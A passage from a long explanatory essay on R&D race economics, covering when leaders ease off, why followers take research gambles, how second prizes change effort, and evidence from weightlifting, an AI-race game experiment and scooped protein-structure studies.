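- Could a single result put the follower in front, and would the leader then quit? A leader that would carry on regardless is much harder to dislodge.
- Is the lead larger than the ground a follower could gain before anyone noticed? A lead of three months means little if rivals learn of each other's progress six months late.
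- Does the follower want the prize more, or make progress more cheaply? It may be the stronger firm despite the distance.
- If the leader is an incumbent, would the discovery protect its present profits or replace them, and how many other ways into the market would it have to block?
- Can the follower change what counts as winning, by publishing or otherwise?

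## Checking whether the leader has reason to ease off

The leader may slow down while the follower is still in the race. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader works harder than the follower, but they assume that what a firm learns within a step does not improve its chances. Doraszelski assumes that it can, and in his model the leader often has reason to ease off.

### Letting past research do the work

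In this model, a firm's hazard rate is

*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*,

where *u* is its current effort and *z* is its stock of knowledge. The constants *λ* and *γ* measure how much each contributes. If *ψ* is 1, every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate. If it is below 1, each unit adds less than the one before, and if it is above 1, each adds more. The stock changes at the rate *u* − *δz*, because effort adds to it while the firm forgets at a rate *δ*, for instance when staff leave.

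Doraszelski also applies the model to a laboratory that grows bacteria. Effort is the number of cultures the laboratory starts today, and the stock is the number still growing. If the laboratory starts no new cultures, the old ones can still produce the discovery. With *δ* at 0.2, as in his main examples, a firm that stops all research still has 82% of its stock after a year and 55% after three.

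The value *V* of a firm's position satisfies

*rV* = *h*(*P* − *V*) + *k*(*Q* − *V*) − *c*(*u*) + *m*(*u* − *δz*) + *nw*.

The equation works like Grossman and Shapiro's, with *r* as the discount rate. The firm wins at rate *h*, which gains it *P* − *V*, and its rival wins at rate *k*, which moves the firm to the loser's payoff *Q*. The firm pays *c*(*u*) for its effort. The last two terms are the change in the firm's value as both firms learn. In these terms, *m* is the value to the firm of one more unit of its own knowledge, *n* is the effect on the firm's value of one more unit of its rival's knowledge, and *w* is the rate at which the rival's knowledge grows.

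If the cost of effort is *u*²/2, the firm's best choice is *u* = *λ*(*P* − *V*) + *m*. The first term reflects the gain from winning now, and the second reflects the value of adding to its knowledge. A firm with a large stock of knowledge is already likely to win, so *V* is close to *P* and winning now would add little. Unless knowledge has increasing returns, another unit of it is also worth less to such a firm. Doraszelski calls the resulting cut in effort the *pure knowledge effect*, because it comes from the firm's own stock and would occur whatever the rival did.

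Solving the full model takes a computer, but a version with fixed knowledge can be solved by hand. Suppose the prize is 100, the loser gets nothing, the discount rate is 5%, and effort that adds *u* to the yearly success rate costs 200*u*² a year. Useful knowledge adds 0.2 to the success rate. Each firm's best effort is then (100 − *V*)/400, where *V* is the firm's expected value from staying in the race.

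| Who has useful knowledge | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Combined spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.180 | 0.180 | 50% | 12.9 |
| Only the leader | 0.122 | 0.198 | 62% | 10.8 |
| Both firms | 0.148 | 0.148 | 50% | 8.8 |

The leader in the second row uses its lead to spend less on research. If it worked at 0.180 against the same follower, its chance of winning would rise from 62% to 66%, but its research spending would more than double. The follower works harder than it would in a level race because, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, it gains more from a success when its rival is faster.

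The leader can remain the favorite even when the follower spends more. In one of Doraszelski's simulations, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge stock that firms reach in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, but the leader still wins 72% of all races and 86% of those that end almost immediately.

A leader that is far enough ahead may do so little research that its stock shrinks, then start rebuilding it once the follower has come closer. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) find something similar in a race where results arrive with a lag and nobody knows whether the innovation is feasible. Firms reduce their investment over time and sometimes pause it, but they don't pause if the lag is short enough.

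### When knowledge favors the leader's effort instead

If knowledge has increasing returns, the follower may work less than the leader early on, because a firm that knows little gains little from learning slightly more. When *ψ* is 2 and *γ* is 1, raising a firm's knowledge stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to its hazard rate, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09. In Doraszelski's example of this case, each firm's stock settles at 0.54 in the long run, and the follower is working harder than the leader by the time the two stocks add up to 0.64.

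Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with constant returns to knowledge and half with increasing returns. With constant returns, the follower always spent more than the leader. With increasing returns, the follower spent more at every position in only 13% of cases. The gap in knowledge still shrank at every position in 68% of them, partly because the firm with more knowledge also forgets more. These figures leave out the 3% of cases that he could not solve accurately enough and the fewer than 1% that contradicted his results, a discrepancy he attributed to numerical problems.

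A bigger limitation is that the model adds the contributions of past knowledge and current effort to the hazard rate, so a firm can make a discovery from old knowledge without any new effort. Doraszelski concedes that if knowledge were useful only when combined with current effort, the leader would have more reason to work and the pattern would shift towards increasing dominance.

If the leader's knowledge in the worked example doubles the success rate it gets from any given effort, instead of adding 0.2, the leader's effort is 0.253 and the follower's is 0.210. The leader now works harder than the follower. Predicting whether a leader will ease off therefore requires knowing whether its past work produces results by itself or makes new work more productive.

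### Races with no finish line

Many firms earn profits throughout their competition rather than a single prize at the end, and those profits depend on who is ahead. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, ask whether the gap between two such firms tends to grow or shrink. They find that the gap tends to change in the direction that raises the firms' joint payoff, meaning their combined profits minus combined research costs.

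Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and its follower nothing, while level firms earn 3 each. If the follower draws level, the leader loses 7 a year and the follower gains only 3. The leader has more at stake, so it has reason to work harder than the follower to keep its lead. Research costs can strengthen this tendency or reverse it, since firms also benefit from reaching positions where neither has to try hard. Budd and his co-authors even find equilibria in which the follower works harder although every other effect favors the leader. The expected pattern of effort influences where the market is heading, which in turn influences effort, so the two can sustain each other.

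Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, measures a firm's position by how many more or fewer innovations it has made than its rival. Firms invest when behind, both to regain the lead and to keep the rival from gaining a lasting one. They also invest when far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead themselves. A firm with a slight lead is therefore the most likely to ease off. In the tug-of-war models, by contrast, effort is highest when the firms are level.

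Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) emphasize in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* that small changes in such a race can decide whether competition continues or one firm stays in front. A forecast for a particular market therefore needs more than the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Working to escape a level rival

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, model two-firm industries. Each success by a leader or a level firm moves it one step ahead and lowers its production costs. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead, but it can do so with a single success, however far behind it is. It may also catch up by imitation, without doing any research.

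For a leader that is *n* steps ahead,

*rV*ₙ = *π*ₙ + *x*(*V*ₙ₊₁ − *V*ₙ) + (*y* + *i*)(*V*₀ − *V*ₙ) − *βx*²/2.

Here *π*ₙ is the leader's current profit, *x* is its success rate, *y* is the follower's success rate, and *i* is the rate of imitation. *V*₀ is the value of being level, and the last term is the cost of research. The leader's best choice is *x* = (*V*ₙ₊₁ − *V*ₙ)/*β*. Its effort depends on how much value one more step would add, not on how much it would lose if the follower caught up. Another step cannot protect the lead, because the follower would still need only one success to catch up.

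If innovations are very large, one step gives the leader almost all the available profit, so the leader stops doing research. The table uses the profits from the previous example, a discount rate of 5% and a research cost of 200*x*².

| | Each level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of time level | New steps per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 0.144 | 0.077 | 21% | 0.61 |
| Level firms earn 1 each instead of 3 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.55 |
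| Imitation at a rate of 0.05 a year | 0.112 | 0.057 | 32% | 0.73 |
| Imitation at a rate of 0.5 a year | 0.031 | 0.014 | 89% | 0.55 |

Level firms work hardest because each wants to escape the other. Tougher competition strengthens this motive by lowering the profit they earn while level. It also gives a follower less reason to catch up, so the industry spends more time with an idle leader. In this example the second effect is larger, and innovation slows. Aghion and his co-authors find such a slowdown only when innovations are too large to match real growth figures. In most of their simulations, tougher competition speeds up innovation. Economists have since tested this prediction in real industries.

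Imitation weakens every firm's incentive to do R&D, since a lead won't last and a follower may catch up without doing any. A low rate of imitation still speeds up innovation, because it keeps bringing the firms back level, where both try to move ahead. As the rate grows without limit, every firm's effort falls to zero.

The leader keeps doing research when innovations are smaller. In a version that the paper fits roughly to the postwar US economy, each step cuts production costs by about 12%, and leaders do some research, but less than firms that are level with their rivals. They do more if catching up becomes harder as the gap grows, because each new step then protects the lead as well as adding profit. Leaders keep going partly because the paper assumes that the first bit of research costs almost nothing. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (Chen and Ming, 2022)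 cites a model by Ludkovski and Sircar in which even the first bit is costly, and firms stop research altogether once the gap reaches a certain size.

### Working out why a leader has slowed down

A leader may therefore ease off because its past work still helps it, because the follower has given up, or because a further step would add little profit. Which reason applies matters most if the follower then catches up. The table compares the examples of the first and third reasons with an example of the second, Grossman and Shapiro's race for a prize of 60 without discounting, where the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. Only changes within a row can be compared, because the examples measure effort on different scales.

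| Why the leader eased off | Leader's effort once the follower is level | Follower's effort once it is level |
|---|---|---|
| Past work keeps paying | Rises by a fifth (0.122 to 0.148) | Falls by a quarter (0.198 to 0.148) |
| The follower had given up | More than doubles (10.0 to 21.5) | Starts again (0 to 21.5) |
| A further step adds little profit | Starts again (0 to 0.144) | Nearly doubles (0.077 to 0.144) |

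If past R&D still improves a firm's chance of success, the race becomes less intense when the laggard catches up. In the other two cases, catching up starts the most intense phase. In Doraszelski's full model, the leader's response also depends on the size of the prize. In his example with constant returns to knowledge, a firm speeds up its R&D as its rival learns if the prize is ten times its original value, and slows down if the prize is a tenth of its original value.

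A leader's research budget alone is not enough to tell whether the firm is relying on past work or current effort. If it is relying on past work, its results should hold up for some time after it cuts spending, and the follower will often be spending more than the leader. If the results dry up within months, the leader was relying on current effort.

The follower's staff and budget are a better guide to whether it has given up than the leader's. A leader should be slow to assume that it is alone if a single breakthrough could end its lead, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' race with a preliminary discovery. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower takes long shots before it drops out, even ones with very low returns, so a sudden run of gambles is a sign that it is still competing.

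If a leader has little to gain from another step, its latest improvements will have barely changed its sales or margins, and it may be moving researchers to other products while the follower keeps working. This explanation doesn't fit a race for a single prize that nobody has won yet, because the last step brings most of the profit. New products are an unreliable measure of the leader's research. Aghion and his co-authors find that a leader more than one step ahead may keep a finished innovation off the market so that the follower cannot learn from it.

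Some leaders slow down for reasons that have little to do with their position in the race. Chen and Ming simulate a 20% fall in an industry's profits and find that the firm with lower research costs raises its effort on average, while the firm with higher costs cuts back. A leader that slows down after profits fall may therefore do so because its research is expensive. A leader may also stop because going further is dangerous, as firms can in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

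## Predicting who takes the bigger research gambles

A firm chooses what kind of research to do as well as how much. Some projects give predictable results, while others usually disappoint and occasionally produce a big advance. A follower has more reason than a leader to choose an unpredictable project, because only an unusually good result will put it ahead.

Suppose the follower is 10 points behind on some measure of quality, and whoever is ahead after one more round of research wins. The leader makes exactly the progress it expects. The follower's progress is normally distributed with the same average. If the standard deviation is 5, the follower needs a result two standard deviations above average to overtake, and its chance of doing so is 2%. If the standard deviation is 20, it needs only half a standard deviation, and its chance is 31%. The larger spread also makes terrible results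 more likely, but a follower that loses by 40 points is no worse off than one that loses by 10.

The follower would accept a lower average result to get this spread. If the riskier project lowered the average by 10 points, the follower would still overtake the leader 16% of the time. It would prefer the safer project only if the riskier one lowered the average by more than 30 points. For a leader, the trade-off is reversed. If the follower's progress were steady and the leader had to choose between the same two projects, the riskier one would have to be 30 points better on average to keep the leader's chance of losing at 2%.

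Park (1987), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, modeled this choice in a two-stage patent race between two firms. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. For example, if the leader will finish in 12 months, a follower on a path that takes exactly 15 months always loses. A path that takes either 9 or 21 months with equal probability also averages 15 months, but the follower wins half the time.

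### When the contest goes on

In a longer contest, a firm whose gamble fails must continue from a worse position. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader still chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one in a race with no end. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) study two firms whose choices affect how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. They find that patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

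In one model, profits depend on the gap between the firms but have a floor and a ceiling. A firm far behind already earns close to the minimum, so it has little to lose from slipping further and more to gain from catching up. A firm far ahead earns close to the maximum, so it has more to lose than to gain.

The rule can fail when the lead is small. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both firms gamble when neither is far ahead, so that a dominant firm emerges quickly. In the earlier example, level firms earn 3 a year each, while a leader earns 10 and its follower earns nothing. A coin toss for the lead would give each firm 5 a year on average, so both would prefer it to staying level.

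A leader may also gamble to make the follower quit. In *Hail Mary Pass*, the firm in front has a constant chance of winning, and the follower cannot win until it takes the lead. Suppose the prize is 100, research costs each firm 10 a year, the leader's success rate is 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 5%. A safe method moves a firm forward one step a year, and progress under a risky method has a standard deviation of one step over a year.

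If only the safe method existed, the follower would quit at once, as in ε-preemption. If a risky method is also available and is equally fast on average, the follower stays in the race until it is 1.18 steps behind. Even if the risky method is only half as fast, the follower stays until it is 1.04 steps behind.

The leader never uses the risky method if it is slower on average, and always uses it if it is at least 17% faster. In between, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to quitting, because a good result then drives the follower out and a bad one probably still leaves the leader in front.

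### When the usual method becomes too expensive

In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016), each firm can use a standard method or a "crazy" one, which is less likely to work. A follower may choose the crazy method because the standard one has become too expensive. A single success with either puts the follower in front. The standard method costs more the further behind the follower is, because the follower must first acquire more of the leader's knowledge and skills. The cost of the crazy method doesn't depend on the gap.

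Suppose a year's work by one team has a 10% chance of success with the standard method and a 4% chance with the crazy one. The crazy method costs 20 a year, or 500 per expected success. The standard method costs the follower 15 a year when it is one step behind, 30 when it is two behind and 60 when it is three behind, or 150, 300 and 600 per expected success. The follower therefore switches when it falls three steps behind. (Andrews also allows for diminishing returns to effort, which this example ignores.)

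This fallback affects the race before either firm uses it, because it makes falling far behind less harmful to the follower and a large lead less valuable to the leader. In Andrews's simulations, making the crazy method slightly cheaper reduces both firms' effort while the gap between them is small.

Andrews's example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s most physicists expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, tried minerals called perovskites instead and far exceeded the previous record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, so joining the main line of research would have been hard for them. The case fits the model, but Andrews chose it knowing that the gamble had succeeded, so it doesn't show how often followers make such gambles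 or how often the gambles fail.

### Copying a rival's method

The follower's chance of overtaking depends on how much the gap varies, and therefore on whether the same luck affects both firms. The table uses the earlier example of a follower that is 10 points behind with a standard deviation of 20.

| What the leader does | Follower's chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Makes steady progress | 31% |
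| Uses an unrelated method that is equally risky | 36% |
| Uses a very similar method (correlation of 0.9) | 13% |
| Uses exactly the same method (correlation of 1) | 0% |

A leader can be safer copying a follower's gamble than avoiding it, because then either both firms advance or neither does. For the same reason, a follower that takes exactly the leader's path cannot overtake the leader.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) fixes both firms' budgets and lets them choose only between two research paths. The firms succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and independently if they choose different ones. Suppose the two firms' positions are worth 100 in total, and a firm's position is worth 50 when they are level, 80 when it is one step ahead and 90 when it is two steps ahead. Path A succeeds 50% of the time and path B 40%.

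A leader that is one step ahead would lose 30 if the follower caught up and gain only 10 from another step, so it wants the gap to stay the same. If both firms took path A, the follower's position would be worth 20. The follower could raise this to 23 by moving to path B, but then the leader would want to move to B too, and the follower would go back to A. In equilibrium, both firms randomize. The leader takes the better path 70% of the time and the follower only 30%, so the gap tends to grow even though they spend the same amount.

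If path B succeeded less than 25% of the time, both firms would take path A, because the follower would lose too much by choosing a different path from the leader. Copying also requires some knowledge of what the rival is doing. Cabral assumes that the firms choose simultaneously, and conjectures that a leader who could see the follower's choice first would be even harder to catch.

Like Gilbert, he draws a comparison with sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race covers its rival. Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov tested this idea in 2015 with data from America's Cup races. Their article for Imperial College London concludes that imitation can be an effective defence for a leader. They point to Meta, which launched products that resembled features of Snapchat and TikTok. They add that imitation may be the wrong strategy when absolute performance matters more than relative performance.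 A leader also cannot copy every rival when several take different courses.

### When a gamble can cost more than the race

A follower may play safe when losing badly is much worse than losing narrowly. Suppose winning is worth 100, a follower that finishes less than 20 points behind keeps 60, and one that finishes further back loses its funding and gets nothing. A follower 10 points behind expects 59.5 if it chooses a standard deviation of 5, but only 53.8 if it chooses 20. It would gamble if a narrow defeat were worth less than 50. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends maximum variability in a weak position and minimum variability in a strong one, but finds that an intermediate level is sometimes best.

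Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* argues that people often avoid a risk of immediate failure even when taking it would improve their odds. It uses the example of an ice hockey team that is a goal down near the end of a game and can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, at the risk of conceding into an empty net.

The follower may take a gamble even if failure would harm others. With a prize of 100 and nothing for the loser, raising its chance of winning from 2% to 31% adds about 29 to its expected winnings. Suppose the riskier project also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs the follower 100 and other people 1,000. The follower's expected loss from an accident is only 10, so it goes ahead, as the rule predicts, although the expected harm to others is 100. It would choose the safer project if it had to pay for all the damage.

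### What weightlifters do

Researchers can rarely observe how risky a firm's project looked before it succeeded or failed, but weightlifters must declare the weight they will attempt before each lift. A failed lift earns nothing, so a heavier choice is a bigger gamble. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 41,550 observations of 3,763 lifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has six attempts, and rankings often change between them, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition.

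Lifters in sixth place announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier than when they were in first, a difference of about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place, and lifters below seventeenth took no more risk than leaders. A simpler estimate, which does not correct for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, shows the same pattern but puts the difference between first and sixth at 0.9 kg.

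The details fit an explanation based on incentives. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, and between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival ahead was far away and the rival behind was close.

The extra risk is modest, however. Each additional kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg lowers it by about 2 points. The lifters furthest behind did not gamble most, although a simple reading of the two-firm models suggests they would. A lifter in fifteenth place is unlikely to reach the medals with any weight worth attempting, and gains little by moving up to twelfth.

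Genakos and Pagliero also found that, at a given weight, lifters were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Fatigue did not explain this, and the researchers suspect psychological pressure. A leader's results may therefore worsen even if it has not chosen a riskier method.

Other sports evidence is less supportive. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions and did not find that trailing teams took the extra risks theory predicts.

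Cambridge Judge Business School's *The 'choke factor'* (2017) points out that weightlifting and drug development both offer rewards that are fixed in advance, go mostly to those at the top and depend on relative performance. Genakos, writing for the World Economic Forum (2017), suggests that a drug company lagging in a patent race may likewise explore riskier projects.

A weightlifter knows the rankings after every round and has a good idea of the odds at each weight. A research firm may know neither, and may not even know whether any method will work. A firm can also follow the same research path as a rival, so that the two are more likely to succeed or fail together, but a lifter has no such option. And a firm that quits saves years of research costs, while a lifter saves little by giving up. Weightlifting is therefore good evidence that people close behind a leader take somewhat more risk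 when the odds are clear, but it cannot show whether firms choose different research paths from their rivals, or how large a gamble they would take before quitting.

### Risk in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a task closer to research. They paired 338 people in a game in which a Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned the player more right away, but raised their risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

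The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant without players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

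A rival's behavior predicted Unsafe choices better than position did. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just done so. Because the Unsafe option was also faster, the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for long shots from a wish to save time by accepting a worse product.

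## Counting what the loser gets: second prizes and feared winners

In most of the races described so far, the loser gets nothing. A real runner-up may still have a product to sell or a paper to publish, or it may suffer because of who won. The *prize spread* is the difference between what a firm gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. Effort depends on this spread, so two races with the same prize for winning can differ greatly in intensity.

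### Why effort follows the spread

Suppose two identical firms compete in a lottery contest. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. A firm that spends *x* against a rival that spends *y* expects a profit of

*L* + (*W* − *L*) × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending costs 1 and adds (*W* − *L*) × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to the firm's expected winnings. The firm does best when this gain equals the cost. Since the firms are identical, *y* equals *x* and the gain becomes (*W* − *L*)/(4*x*). Setting this equal to 1 gives each firm's spending as (*W* − *L*)/4, a quarter of the prize spread.

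| With a prize of 100, the loser | Prize spread | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets nothing | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Gets 40 | 60 | 15 | 55 |
| Suffers a harm of 60 | 160 | 40 | −20 |

In the last row, both firms race even though each expects to lose 20, because a firm that quit would leave the prize to its rival and lose 60. Both would be better off if the race had never started, and better still if they tossed a coin for the prize, since the toss would be worth 20 to each on average. Neither firm can bring about either outcome alone. A firm's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it expects to gain from the race.

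In this contest each firm's expected profit is *W*/4 + 3*L*/4. An extra 1 for the loser is worth 0.75 to each firm, because each loses half the time and also spends 0.25 less. An extra 1 for the winner is worth 0.25, because each firm expects to gain 0.5 but spends half of that competing harder.

The firms may also have different spreads. If losing would harm one firm by 60 while its rival would only miss the prize, their spreads are 160 and 100. The first firm spends 37.9, the second spends 23.7, and the first wins 62% of the time. The incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's auction had the same kind of advantage, with a spread of 65 against the entrant's 35.

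### Paying a firm to finish or paying it to lose

The effect of a second prize depends on what the loser must do to collect it. A drug company that loses the race by a year can still sell its own medicine, but only if it finishes developing it. A firm with shares in its rival, by contrast, profits from the rival's success even if it stopped its own research long ago.

Suppose a follower has a 16% chance of winning 100 and must spend another 20 to finish, whether it comes first or second. If the loser gets nothing, continuing is worth 16 − 20, or −4, so the follower quits. A reward of 40 for finishing second makes continuing worth 29.6, so the follower stays. If the follower could collect the 40 without finishing, continuing would still be worth 29.6, but stopping would be worth 40, so it would quit. It would quit even if finishing cost only 15, although at that cost it would stay in a race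 with no second prize.

A second prize also affects firms that are level. The table uses a memoryless race with a first prize of 100, a discount rate of 5% and a yearly research cost of 200 times the square of the success rate.

| Second prize | Each firm's success rate | Average wait for the first finish | Loser's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 2.8 years | 0 |
| 40 for finishing second | 0.160 | 3.1 years | 0.062 |
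| 40 for losing | 0.130 | 3.8 years | 0 |

Both second prizes delay the first discovery because they narrow the gap between what the winner and the loser get. The reward for finishing narrows it less because it is worth only 15 to a firm at the moment it loses, since the firm must still do the work and wait for the result.

Organizers of real innovation contests often attach such a condition. *Tournaments with a Standard* cites the XPRIZE for carbon removal, which offered a top prize of $50 million and three further prizes of $10 million, but only for working systems that removed at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a race for driverless cars over 142 miles of desert. The best car covered 7.32 miles, so nobody met the standard.

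### When several prizes draw out more effort

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between first and second place. He suggested a ratio of three to one but didn't say what the organizer was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2000) take up his question in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* for an organizer who wants to maximize total effort. Their contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the organizer awards the prizes in order of effort, highest first.

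Moving money from the first prize to the second makes the strongest contestants try less, because they were competing mainly for first place. Contestants of middling ability try harder, because they now have a realistic chance of winning something. When the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly, the effort lost from the strongest always exceeds the effort gained from the middle, so a single prize is best.

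If each increase in effort costs more than the last, several prizes may be better than one. Suppose the cost of effort is the effort squared. A strong contestant that cuts its effort from 10 to 9 saves 19. A weaker one that spends 19 more can raise its effort from 3 to 5.3, so the same money buys more effort from the contestant that was doing less.

Moldovanu and Sela's result requires at least three contestants. With only two, the loser gets the second prize even with no effort, so only the difference between the prizes affects effort. A second prize of this kind therefore cannot raise effort in a two-firm race.

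The best way to divide prizes also depends on luck. *Tournaments with a Standard* models identical contestants whose results depend on effort and chance. A single prize draws out the most effort when increasingly good results quickly become rare, as they do under a normal distribution. When a few results are far better than the rest, equal prizes for everyone who meets the standard work best, because the top results tend to be far apart and a little more effort would rarely change who comes first.

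A single prize looks better again if contestants can choose their own gambles, as the follower with two research methods could. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that in such contests giving everything to the winner maximizes expected effort, whatever the shape of the cost of effort. Before adding a second prize, an organizer therefore needs to know whether firms can change their methods as well as their budgets.

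### When it is better to be second

If a patented invention is cheap enough to imitate, the second firm may do better than the first.

Suppose a new product costs 60 to develop. It is worth 160 to a firm that has the market to itself and 70 to each of two firms that share it. If imitation costs 10, the first firm earns 10 and the second earns 60. The prize spread is −50, so each firm waits for the other to go first, although either would make a profit by starting. If imitation costs 80, the second firm stays out and the first earns 100, so both firms rush to be first.

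In Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019), *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, two firms choose when to enter a market whose future size is uncertain. The firms wait if the cost of imitation is below a critical level and race if it is above. Their joint value is highest at the critical level, where neither waits too long nor rushes for the sake of its position. Waiting is more likely in markets that grow quickly and unpredictably, because a firm that delays can see how demand develops. It is also more likely when the two products would compete only weakly.

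Scholars disagree about whether the law should give the second inventor a share. A permissive rule lets a firm that later makes the same invention independently compete with the patent holder. Some legal scholars and economists favor this because it lowers prices. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, object that it can turn a race into a waiting game and encourage firms to spend money duplicating what others have found. They conclude that winner-take-all is better in a broad range of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

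The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about research costs. As Billette de Villemeur and colleagues explain, Denicolò and Franzoni assume that firms pay for research continuously, and their case for winner-take-all is strongest when duplication is expensive and competition between the products is weak. La Manna, MacLeod and de Meza instead assume that firms pay a fixed amount at the start, and they find conditions that favor the permissive rule. Henry proposes letting a late inventor share the patent if it finishes within a set period. This rewards finishing second, but a firm that waited for its rival to succeed could miss the deadline.

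### What scientists lose by being second

Economists have usually assumed that scientific races are winner-take-all as well. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what the loser gets. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, so competitors are easier to identify than in most fields.

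Journals require researchers to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team made its deposit before the first team's structure became public. In these cases, the second team had finished independently and would probably have been first without its rival. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

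In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its experimental data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper, published in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

Losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88% of which published. Their papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. On average, the losing paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

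Journal placement accounts for most of the scooped team's citation loss. Among races in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation gap was 16%, but it fell to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Teams that learned late in the review process that they had been scooped could still publish in a top journal, but those that learned before submitting rarely could. Some journals now consider scooped papers during a grace period, which narrows the prize spread.

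If citations were the whole prize, the winner would get about 29 and the loser 23, a difference of 6. In the lottery contest, each team would then put in effort worth 1.5 citations. If the loser got nothing, that would rise to 7.2, almost five times as much.

Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to the papers they published over the next five years. Winners averaged 497 such citations each, so losers received about 100 fewer, a much larger loss than the 6 citations lost on the original paper. Losers with up to seven years of publishing experience received 34% fewer, and more experienced ones received 16% fewer. The newer scientists were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences within five years. A junior scientist therefore has more reason to fear losing than the 44% share suggests.

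Researchers' effort depends on how much they believe they stand to lose, and they overestimate that loss. Hill and Stein presented 822 structural biologists with a hypothetical race.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

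A loss of 59% would mean a spread of 17 citations instead of 6. Scientists who believed this would race almost three times as hard as the measured loss justifies. But only 9% of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted answered the survey, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply.

Reputation changes how the two teams share the credit. When a well-known laboratory beats a little-known one, it receives 65% of their combined citations. When the little-known laboratory wins, it receives only 46%, so the famous loser still gets more. Coming first adds 11 percentage points to either laboratory's share, raising the famous one's from 54% to 65% and the little-known one's from 35% to 46%. If the combined total is the same whoever wins, both have equal reason to hurry.

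These races were almost over when one team won, so they cannot show how effort responds to falling behind. Hill and Stein learned more about this from teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. They added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does and often built on the winner's result. They stopped racing and made a different product, which offset part of the loss. The archive has no record of teams that abandoned their projects at that stage.

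The loss may be larger than in fields where two papers on the same question can reach different answers. It may be smaller than in pure mathematics, where a second proof adds less than a repeated experiment does. (A companion paper by Hill and Stein finds that competition to publish first also lowers the quality of the work.)

### When it matters who wins

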